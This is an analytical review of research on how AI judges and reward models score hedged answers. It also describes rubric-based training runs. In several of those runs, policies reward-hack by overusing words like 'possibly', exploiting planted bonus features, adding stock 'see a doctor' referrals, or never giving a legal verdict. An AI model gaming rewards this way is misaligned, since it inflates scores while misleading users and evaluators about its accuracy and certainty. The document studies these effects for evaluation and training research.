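*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, the main test of how judges treat hedges. Its first part has 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot and already marked right or wrong by people. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o add a hedge or a strengthener to each answer without changing its content, then checked the results by hand and corrected about 2% of them. They used the 20 most common hedges and 20 most common strengtheners from chatbot answers collected by Zhou and colleagues, in proportion to their frequency.

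Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and judged whether that last answer was correct, replying only "Yes" or "No". The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthener | Right, hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthener | Wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
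| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

All five judges accepted hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate for right answers by 3 to 47 percentage points. The bias made the judges look more accurate on wrong answers, because those should be rejected anyway.

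Lee and colleagues are probably mistaken in describing GPT-4-turbo as an exception that preferred answers with markers. Their separate results for the two question sets add up to the overall figures only if GPT-4-turbo's columns for right and wrong answers were swapped in the main table. The table above uses the corrected order, in which GPT-4-turbo penalises hedges slightly, like the other judges.

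The penalty was smaller for the Bing chatbot's right answers, at 26 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for GPT-4o.

Some of the rejections are defensible. About 15% of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I don't know", which are closer to abstentions. Another 7% were "seems unlikely", which could reverse the claim it is attached to. But people given the same kind of task hardly reacted to the hedges. Nine people, three for each style, graded 100 of the questions with the reference answer visible. They agreed with the original human marks 87.3% of the time on plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of one judgement in 300. However, the three who graded hedged answers agreed with each other somewhat less, and nobody was asked which style they preferred.

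If a "Yes" from GPT-4o earned one point as a training reward, a hedge would lower the reward for right answers by an average of 0.19 points. The hedge lost the full point on 19.4% of questions and made no difference on nearly all the others. By the earlier formula with β = 0.1, a policy that hedged on 5% of right answers before training would still hedge on about 4% afterwards if it could tell these questions apart. If every right answer lost 0.19 points instead, hedging would fall to 0.8%. Real policies can tell the questions apart only imperfectly, so the result would probably fall somewhere in between.

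### Comparing two answers without a key

EMBER's second part has 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges had to pick the right one without a reference answer. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

| Judge | Both plain | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged | Both hedged |
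|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% |

When only the right answer was hedged, Llama-3-8B chose it slightly less often than it would have by guessing. Strengtheners also hurt an answer's chances compared with plain wording, but by less than hedges did. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in a reward model's scores. When both answers were hedged, the penalties mostly cancelled out.

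Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are less sensitive to markers. That fits the paired comparisons but not the single grades, where GPT-4o lost 19 points on GPT-4's hedged right answers and GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5. Llama-3-70B showed the opposite pattern to GPT-4o, losing 3 points in single grading and 16.5 in pairs. A judge that shows little bias in one format can therefore be substantially biased in the other.

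The bias can also reverse a comparison between models and lead a developer who relies on the judge to pick the weaker one. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, the hedges lowered GPT-4o's score relative to GPT-3.5-turbo's by about 1.6 points.

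These judges all date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The scores show how large the bias could be in those judges, but the penalty in a 2026 judge could be quite different.

### Kimi K2's rules against hedging

The judges in EMBER penalised hedges without being told to. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao, Charles and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on its model of that name, describes a judge that was instructed to penalise them. Kimi K2 graded its own work on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. One copy, the actor, wrote several answers to a prompt, and another, the critic, compared them in pairs using written rules.

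The core rules favour short, direct answers, with "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. Two stricter rules forbid praising the user at the start of an answer and explaining why the answer is good. Neither bans hedging. But according to the report's discussion of limitations, the strict rules also prohibit "explicit disclaimers, or hedging language", such as "I might be wrong", so the printed list may be incomplete.

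Moonshot's researchers warn that the rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They suggest that later versions could treat calibrated doubt more carefully. They report no measurement of the effect, such as how often Kimi K2 hedged before and after this training. The critic could also weigh most of the rules against its own judgement, so some hedged answers may have won comparisons despite the written ban.

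The ban would presumably cover "I am not a doctor", but it is less clear whether it would cover "see a doctor", which medical rubrics often reward.

Kimi K2's training compared each answer's reward r with r̄, the average reward for answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, it minimised the average of:

(r − r̄ − τ log(new probability / old probability))²

The expression is zero when the new probability equals the old one times exp((r − r̄) / τ). This resembles the earlier formula for the best policy, with τ in place of β, but "old" here means the previous version of the policy instead of the starting model. A small penalty can therefore build up over many updates. If each update cut the odds of hedging by a tenth, ten updates would cut them by 65%.

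Other parts of the training could have countered overconfidence. A separate judge checked for factual claims that the provided material didn't support, and its scores also served as a reward. Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that had checkable answers, which should have made it better at judging correctness. But if a rule bans hedging regardless of correctness, a critic applying it would still mark hedged answers down.

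### A rule that asks whether the doubt is warranted

UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-judged preference data, takes nearly the opposite approach. Melikidze and colleagues reproduce its honesty prompt, which asks the judge whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The main scores are:

| Answer | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 5 |
| Correct but unsure | 4 |
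| "I don't know" | 3 |
| Entirely wrong and unsure | 2 |
| Entirely wrong and confident | 1 |

This is the ordering Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, with abstention in the middle. Hedging takes one point off the score of a right answer and adds one to the score of a wrong answer.

Suppose a policy's answer is entirely right with probability p and otherwise entirely wrong. Its average honesty score is 1 + 4p if it sounds confident, 2 + 2p if it hedges and 3 if it says "I don't know". Sounding confident scores best when p is above 50%, and saying "I don't know" scores best when p is below 50%. Hedging is never the best choice, although the rule appears to favor it.

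Under this prompt, hedging can raise the score of a partly wrong answer. An answer with significant mistakes gets a 2 if it sounds confident and a 3 if it sounds unsure. An answer with minor errors gets a 4 if it expresses general doubt about subtle mistakes, such as "I'm not sure". It can get a 5 if it identifies the errors precisely and says where else it might be mistaken, such as "I could be wrong about the dose".

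Honesty is one of four scores, alongside instruction following, truthfulness and helpfulness. If all four count equally, a one-point change in honesty changes the average by a quarter of a point. Melikidze and colleagues introduce two methods for selecting pairs of answers. The scores in the selected pairs differ by more than 2.5 points on average, so a hedge would seldom change which answer scores higher.

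The pipeline also gives each model a randomly chosen principle before it answers, and one of the sample instructions encourages words like "I guess" and "perhaps" when the model is unsure. Some hedges in the data therefore result from an instruction that other models answering the same question didn't get.

### A judge that doesn't know the answer

Under the honesty prompt, the judge must compare the answer with the "ground truth", but the prompt doesn't provide it. The judge therefore has to decide whether the answer is right, and any mistake reverses the rule's effect. If it marks a false claim as true, it gives the confident version a 5 and the hedged version a 4, even though the rule was meant to reward doubt about false claims.

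Such mistakes are fairly common. Melikidze and colleagues tested three possible judges on the factual questions in RewardBench 2, and the judges scored 69%, 79% and 85%. If a judge accepts more than half of a policy's wrong answers, hedging on wrong answers lowers their average score. In EMBER, Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers with the reference answer available. Judges and policies also learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. The judge would then be least reliable on the questions where the policy most needs to express doubt.

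Hedges can also change the judge's view of whether an answer is right. GPT-4o's error rates from EMBER give a rough idea of what this would do to the honesty scores:

| GPT-4's answer | Average score, confident | Average score, hedged | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.71 | 3.47 | −1.23 |
| Wrong | 1.72 | 2.23 | +0.51 |

With a perfect judge, the effects would be −1 and +1, and hedging would beat sounding confident whenever the policy was right less than 50% of the time. These error rates lower that cut-off to 29%, so a policy that was right only 40% of the time would do better by sounding confident. The calculation assumes that GPT-4o would make the same errors when grading honesty. It may understate those errors, because the EMBER figures come from a test with reference answers.

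### Reading the weights and rewriting the instructions

Developers can also estimate what a judge rewards from the choices it makes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, including one on overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models each read the full constitution and ranked sets of answers by how well the answers followed it. The same models also scored the answers on each criterion, and the researchers fitted weights to the criteria so that the weighted total predicted the rankings.

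The study doesn't report the fitted weights for overstated certainty or caveats, so it doesn't show whether these judges favoured hedges. It does show that a judge's choices can contradict its instructions. The weight fitted to Gemma 3's rankings for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Adding a penalty for sycophancy and training on the answers that then scored highest made all three models less sycophantic.

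Hedging would be harder to correct this way. A fixed weight on hedges has the same problem as Kimi K2's ban. A weight on overstated certainty avoids this problem only if the judge can tell how certain an answer should be.

A simpler option is to tell the judge to ignore hedges. In a separate test of how fully the trained models carried out requests, Gaebler and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, that "warnings, hedges, or appended caveats do not lower the score". They didn't test whether it followed this instruction.

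Lee and colleagues tried something similar with Llama-3-70B, warning it that epistemic markers "may be deceiving". In a separate run, they asked it to reason before giving its verdict. They report that both methods made the judge more robust, but the results depend on the format. The table shows the drop in percentage points when the right answer was hedged.

| Instruction | Single grading, GPT-4's answers | Paired with a plain wrong answer |
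|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With the warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With reasoning first | 13.6 | 7.7 |

Having the judge reason first more than halved the penalty when it compared answers in pairs, but more than quadrupled it when it graded answers one at a time. The warning made little difference in either format, perhaps because the word "deceiving" gives a judge reason to distrust the hedged answer rather than ignore the hedge.

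## Training runs in which models learned to hedge for reward

Most of the reward models and AI judges tested so far penalise hedges, so training a policy against them is unlikely to make it hedge more. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case by adding a preference for hedging words to a reward and training a model against it. The model learned to hedge far too much and got worse at its main task.

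### A reward that favoured "possibly"

The main task was to follow precise instructions, on which the researchers could check whether an answer was correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write answers, then sorted them by correctness and by whether they were confident or hedged. Hedged answers used words like "possibly" and "maybe", while confident ones could include intensifiers like "very" and "absolutely".

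Most of the preference pairs contained a right answer and a wrong one in the same style, which taught the reward model to value correctness. The rest contained a hedged answer and a confident one that were equally correct, with the hedged answer marked as preferred. These pairs made up 10% of the data in one mixture and 20% in the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each mixture, then trained Llama against each reward model in three separate runs.

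With the 20% mixture, the policy improved at the task at first. As training continued, it used more hedging words and its correctness fell. With the 10% mixture, correctness also fell, but the overuse of hedges was less obvious. Viswanathan and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state the values in the text, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

One test prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the policy answered that it was "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". By step 112, it also added "possibly" to its explanations, with phrases like "hard to get out of possibly due to".

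A policy could earn both rewards by adding a hedge to a correct answer, so it isn't obvious why correctness should fall. The bonuses for hedging may add up to more than the reward for being correct. If a right answer is worth four points and each "possibly" is worth one, five hedges more than make up for a mistake. The extra words can also break an instruction about length or wording. The study doesn't test either explanation.

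The mixtures probably favoured hedging more strongly than ordinary preference data would. The hedged response was preferred in every hedging pair. Because no pair contradicted this preference, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling however large the bonus for hedging grows, so a small share of the data can teach a large bonus if training goes on long enough. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, by contrast, hedges were slightly more common in rejected responses than in preferred ones.

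### Why small bonuses grow, and how rounding limits them

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight correct answers, seven are plain and score 4.0, and one is hedged and scores 4.1. The hedged answer's advantage is about 2.6, and each plain answer's is about −0.4. These advantages would be the same if the hedge added 0.001 points or a full point, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

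The same bonus matters much less when some answers are wrong. If four of the eight answers scored 0, the standard deviation would be about 2, and a hedge worth 0.1 points would raise an answer's advantage by 0.05. So a preference for hedges should influence training most once the policy gets nearly every answer in a group right. That would fit the early improvement and later decline in the 20% runs, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

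A reward model's benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Answer | Score | Rounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 7 | 2 |
| Right, plain | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 1 |

The reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, so its accuracy is perfect, but it still favours hedges among equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Their remedy is to sort the answers to each prompt into a few levels and give every answer in a level the same reward. If all the correct answers then have the same reward, their advantages are zero and training doesn't push the policy towards hedging.

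To find the levels, the researchers first estimate how precise each score is. They run the reward model four times on each answer with a random 2% of its internal values switched off, and measure the spread σ of the results. Treating the scores as normally distributed, they then calculate the chance that two answers' true scores are within a chosen margin m of each other:

P(|r₁ − r₂| < m), where r₁ − r₂ has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

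Answers can share a level only if this chance is above a threshold for every pair of answers in that level. With a margin of 3, a spread of 1 for each score and a threshold of 80%, the two right answers in the table share a level, since the chance for them is about 92%. The chance for a right and a wrong answer is at most 8%, so they get different levels.

With rounded rewards, the policy hedged less and still did well at the main task. At step 64 it answered the riddle with "I am a Casino", though its explanation still contained "may" and "likely". It gave the same answer at step 112. A simpler method, which clips the most extreme 20% of the scores, worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture.

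On a benchmark of questions with several good answers, rounding raised the share of ties that a reward model called GRM recognised from 41% to 79%, but it lowered the share of good answers that GRM scored clearly above bad ones from 97% to 83%. Another drawback is that the levels are numbered in order, whatever the distance between them, so a hedging bonus large enough to put hedged answers in their own level can count as much as getting the answer right.

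The method should also weaken small penalties on hedges, because it ignores small differences in either direction, but for the same reason it could erase a small reward for justified doubt. It couldn't remove the largest penalties that Fein and colleagues measured, where a hedge lowered a right answer's score by more than its lead over a wrong answer. The evidence on hedging comes from one base model, one training algorithm and a preference the researchers planted.

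### Hedges that came with politeness

A developer could also accidentally teach a reward model to favour hedges. The main experiments in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained reward models to prefer harmful advice. As a control, the researchers trained a copy of Skywork's Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as chosen. They didn't intend to teach it about hedging, but the chosen answers averaged 6.05 hedges and the rejected ones 4.43.

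They then tested the reward model on 799 new pairs, each with one sound and one harmful answer. For each pair, they compared the difference in score with the difference in the number of hedges. The correlation was 0.26 after the politeness training, up from 0.07 for the original reward model. The answer with more hedges therefore tended to score somewhat higher, but the difference in hedges accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the score differences.

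The result doesn't show that the reward model learned to reward hedges themselves. The politer answers were also longer and less specific, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. The model may have learned to reward some other feature of polite answers that goes with hedging in the new pairs. The pattern also varies from pair to pair. In the one control pair the paper prints, about afternoon headaches, the rejected answer is more hedged, with phrases like "in many cases" and "it would often be advisable".

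The correlation could also have risen even if hedges affected scores no more than before. The politeness training reduced the average score gap between sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3. With content affecting scores so much less, an existing slight preference for hedges could have become easier to detect. Scoring the same answers with and without hedges, both before and after the training, would measure the change directly.

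If the preference is real, it could have side effects. After the politeness training, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero. The harmful answers contained more hedges on average (3.40 against 2.63), and the researchers suggest that this may partly explain the change. They also note that the harmful answers were more reassuring, as the politer training answers had been. They didn't train a chatbot against this reward model, so it is unknown whether one would have learned to hedge from it.

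### How soon a policy finds a rewarded phrase

A policy learns only from phrases it produces, so how soon it finds a bonus for hedging depends on how often it already hedges. If it hedges in 5% of its answers, about a third of groups of eight answers will contain at least one hedged answer to compare with the others. If it hedges in 0.1% of its answers, fewer than 1% of groups will. The earlier exp(Δ/β) example gives the best policy at the end of training, but not how long it takes to get there.

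Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when reward hacking begins, using a test environment called CHERRL. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked for one planted feature, which added 0.5 to the reward. The researchers tested four features, one at a time: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on general instruction following, using the VerInstruct dataset, and on medical questions from HealthBench. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

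The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues compared the step at which exploitation began with how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

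| Task | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature had appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to find the bonus, and makes a feature that mostly appears in bad answers rarer. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is based on six runs, and the features also differed in other ways. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the feature, possibly because it produced the feature too rarely.

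CHERRL didn't test hedges, so applying its result to them is an inference. On factual questions, a policy should take longer to find a bonus for hedging, because models hedge more when they are wrong. The results of Zhou and colleagues imply an odds ratio of about 0.54, close to the lowest value in the table, at which hacking began at step 478. A policy could find the bonus much sooner if cautious answers tend to be better, as they might be in medicine.

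Once hacking has begun, how quickly a feature spreads seems to depend on how easy it is to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time and managed blessings and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but it got the fixed format right only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. Adding "possibly" to a sentence is easy, so a policy would probably exploit a bonus for hedging soon after finding it. The riddle answers fit this, since the policy was already hedging at step 32.

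The policy also learned less about the task when the reward included a planted feature. Training on HealthBench without a planted feature raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the score reached only 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

### Captions that avoid mistakes by hedging

A policy may also hedge because a vague claim is harder to mark wrong. A caption that describes a car as "red or possibly orange" covers two answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for detailed image captions with two guards against this. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption and checks each one against the image. It is instructed to count a hedge as an error if the image is clear, but to allow one if the image is ambiguous.

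The second guard is a formula that reduces the reward for a caption with too many hedges:

final reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A caption can have one hedge for every 90 words, rounded down, without losing reward. One hedge over that limit reduces the reward by about 10%. A 200-word caption with seven hedges is five over the limit and keeps about 61% of its reward. The researchers set the penalty coefficient to 0.1 without tuning it.

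The penalty takes more points from good captions than from bad ones. Five excess hedges lower a reward of 0.9 by 0.35 points, but a reward of 0.3 by 0.12. A good caption should lose more points for hedging, but the formula never rewards doubt about a wrong claim. The formula also doesn't account for the image, so a caption of a blurred photograph can lose points for hedges that the judge would accept. The word list includes "about" and "around" as well as "possibly" and "hard to tell", so a simple match might count "people sitting around a table" as a hedge. A policy can also add another hedge without penalty by writing 90 more words.

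With the formula, hedges made up 0.89% of the words in the trained policy's captions, compared with 1.75% without it. In a 200-word caption, that is about two hedges instead of three or four. The captions also averaged slightly fewer false claims (1.52 against 1.60) and slightly more omitted facts (0.80 against 0.76), but these differences are small for a test of 160 images. The policy could therefore drop about half its hedges without making more false claims. The comparison doesn't include the hedging rate before training, so it can't show that the reward had made the policy hedge more.

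A policy can also avoid mistakes by leaving things out. When the researchers had the judge give each caption a single score from 0 to 10, the policy's captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. The researchers had also instructed the judge to penalise strategic hedging when giving those scores, so saying less may have been safer. In the new reward, they give a neutral score to any caption in which the judge finds no differences to check, because full marks would have favoured short, noncommittal captions.

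### Legal answers that never reach a verdict

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer. The model stopped giving answers altogether. The reward was a weighted sum of three counts, each measured relative to the starting model's answers: citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). It had no term for caution, and it didn't depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether that answer was correct.

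On 320 test questions, the share of responses that gave a properly formatted "Yes" or "No" fell from 90% to 10.9%. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, because a response without an answer counted as wrong. Before training, the model correctly answered one question about a contract clause in two words, "Answer: Yes". After training, it explained the clause confidently in 203 words but never answered the question.

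Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that responses ran out of space before reaching the answer. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many were probably cut off. Letting the trained model write longer responses would show how often it still leaves the answer out, but they haven't run that test.

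They also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under any reward based only on style, as long as leaving out the answer carries no penalty. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer. But under that assumption, adding "Answer: Yes" to a long response doesn't lower the reward, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out. Never answering earns more reward only if responses with answers tend to be shorter, or if the answer takes up space where other text would earn more.

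When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. This is weak evidence that it had kept its legal ability and answered only when it was likely to be right. The 66% figure comes from about 35 answers, and in a smaller test during the training run, only one of five answers was right. All the results come from a single training run.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest putting the answer first and stopping the reward for length before responses reach the limit. They also propose penalizing responses that contain no answer, which wouldn't require knowing the correct answer. However, this penalty would also apply to an honest "I don't know", and a model could avoid it by guessing.

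## Medical rubrics that award points for advising a doctor's visit

Most of the rewards described so far either ignored caution or penalised it, unless researchers had deliberately made them favour it. Medical rubrics are the main exception, because they often list a referral among the things a good answer should contain. A chatbot can therefore earn points by adding "please see a doctor", and a rubric can easily award the same points whether that is the most important sentence in the answer or filler.

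### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the chatbot must write the next reply in each. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. The conversations cover seven themes (listed in the National Law Review), and the two most relevant here are emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

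An AI judge, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. The score for one conversation is:

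score = total points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

The overall result is the average across conversations. In one of them, a user has neck pain from leaning over a phone and is "pretty sure it's not an emergency". *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints three of the criteria:

- +9 for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture
- +6 for advice to text less and call more
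- −5 if the reply fails to recommend seeing a professional should numbness set in, or should any headaches, tingling or weakness get worse

If these criteria were the whole rubric, a reply with both pieces of posture advice would score 0.67 without the referral and 1 with it. The full rubric has more criteria, so the real difference is smaller. Negative points can also encourage added content, since the only way to avoid the penalty here is to add a sentence.

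The theme on uncertainty, which some papers call hedging, can favour both admitting uncertainty and recommending a doctor's visit. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) includes a conversation in which the user demands a single final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The study's medical assistant replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, named possible causes ranging from dehydration to infection, and recommended seeing a professional. Any direct answer would have been a guess, though a crowdworker might have preferred one.

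HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which cover behaviour that physicians broadly agreed on. Nine concern hedging, more than any other theme, and six concern emergency referrals. The criteria don't reward every referral. For the message "My baby has a fever", one criterion, quoted in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), requires a reply that conveys enough urgency without being "overly alarmist". It also rules out an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. A frightening reply that sent every feverish baby to hospital could lose the criterion's five points. But the criterion is more about tone and clarity than about whether the baby needs a doctor, so it is only a partial check on needless referrals.

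Other medical rubrics reward referrals too. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, has a pass-or-fail item called "Escalation and referral" in its uncertainty category. A doctor can be quite certain that a patient needs a referral, so this grouping, though understandable, doesn't always fit.

### What HealthBench Professional changed

A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks written by physicians, covering consultation, research and writing. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give its new scoring formula, which adjusts for length:

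adjusted score = rubric score − 0.0147 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The adjustment discourages long answers far more than routine referrals. It deducts about 0.24, nearly a quarter of the available marks, from a reply of 10,000 characters, but only 0.003 for a referral of 100 characters. If a criterion worth a tenth of the available points asks for that referral, adding it gains about 34 times what the adjustment deducts. A chatbot could then add the same sentence to every answer and raise its average score even if only one task in 30 rewarded it, provided no other criterion penalised it.

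The change of audience may matter more, because the new tasks are requests from clinicians. Advice to see a doctor is seldom useful to them, although a suggestion to involve a specialist might be.

### A policy that learned to give referrals

HealthBench grades finished models, but developers also use similar rubrics as training rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. The reward was the share of the rubric's points that an AI judge gave the answer.

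The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to look for. The table shows how often the answers met each type of criterion before and after training, weighted by the points each criterion carried.

| Type of criterion | Share of points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
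| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Checks for errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers rose the most. Mahmoud and colleagues' example of this type is that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". This is a referral rather than a credential disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", but an automatic classifier did the sorting, and the type may include other warnings.

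The total score rose by 13.5 percentage points. Each type's contribution to that gain is its weight, meaning its share of the available points, multiplied by its own rise. Safety disclaimers contributed about 2.9 percentage points, just over a fifth of the gain, with a twelfth of the weight. Specific facts contributed about 6.2 but carried nearly half the weight. Per point available, referrals seem to have been much easier to learn than medical facts.

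To see whether the answers had improved, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rate them without seeing the rubric. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
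| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When the same three models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

The fall in the safety rating is small, but it is the most relevant result. The criteria for rating safety included "appropriate caveats" and counted missing warnings as a fault, so more referrals should have raised the rating. The answers also contained more false claims by the end of training, which could have cancelled out the benefit. Or the original answers may already have had the caveats these judges considered necessary, so adding more made little difference.

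The result isn't due only to a weak training judge. The figures above come from training with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel of strong models on 92% of medical criteria. With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the average overall rating fell by more than twice as much. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied. During medical training, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

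Judges sometimes gave full credit for a recommendation when the criterion also required an explanation of why it was needed. This common mistake would especially favor stock referrals. For example, if a criterion asked the chatbot to explain that a rash could be infected and so needs an examination, a lenient judge would give full credit for "see a doctor" alone.

### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

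Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the problem is partly the balance of the rubrics. About 90% of the points in the training rubrics were for including something, such as a fact, a referral or a heading, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer about chest pain could mislead is much harder than listing what it should include. A policy can therefore gain points by adding material, and a boilerplate referral is about the easiest material to add.

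HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of its points for inclusion and 22.5% for avoidance, but safety disclaimers have more weight, at 18.6%. The printed example is again a referral: "Advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation." When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the trained policy on HealthBench, it satisfied 56.2% of these criteria, up from 45.4% before training. Judges without the rubric rated its safety about the same as before (5.14 against 5.11) and its overall quality slightly lower (4.41 against 4.64). Quality therefore fell much less on questions with rubrics written by physicians, although the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and its answers to those questions lengthened less.

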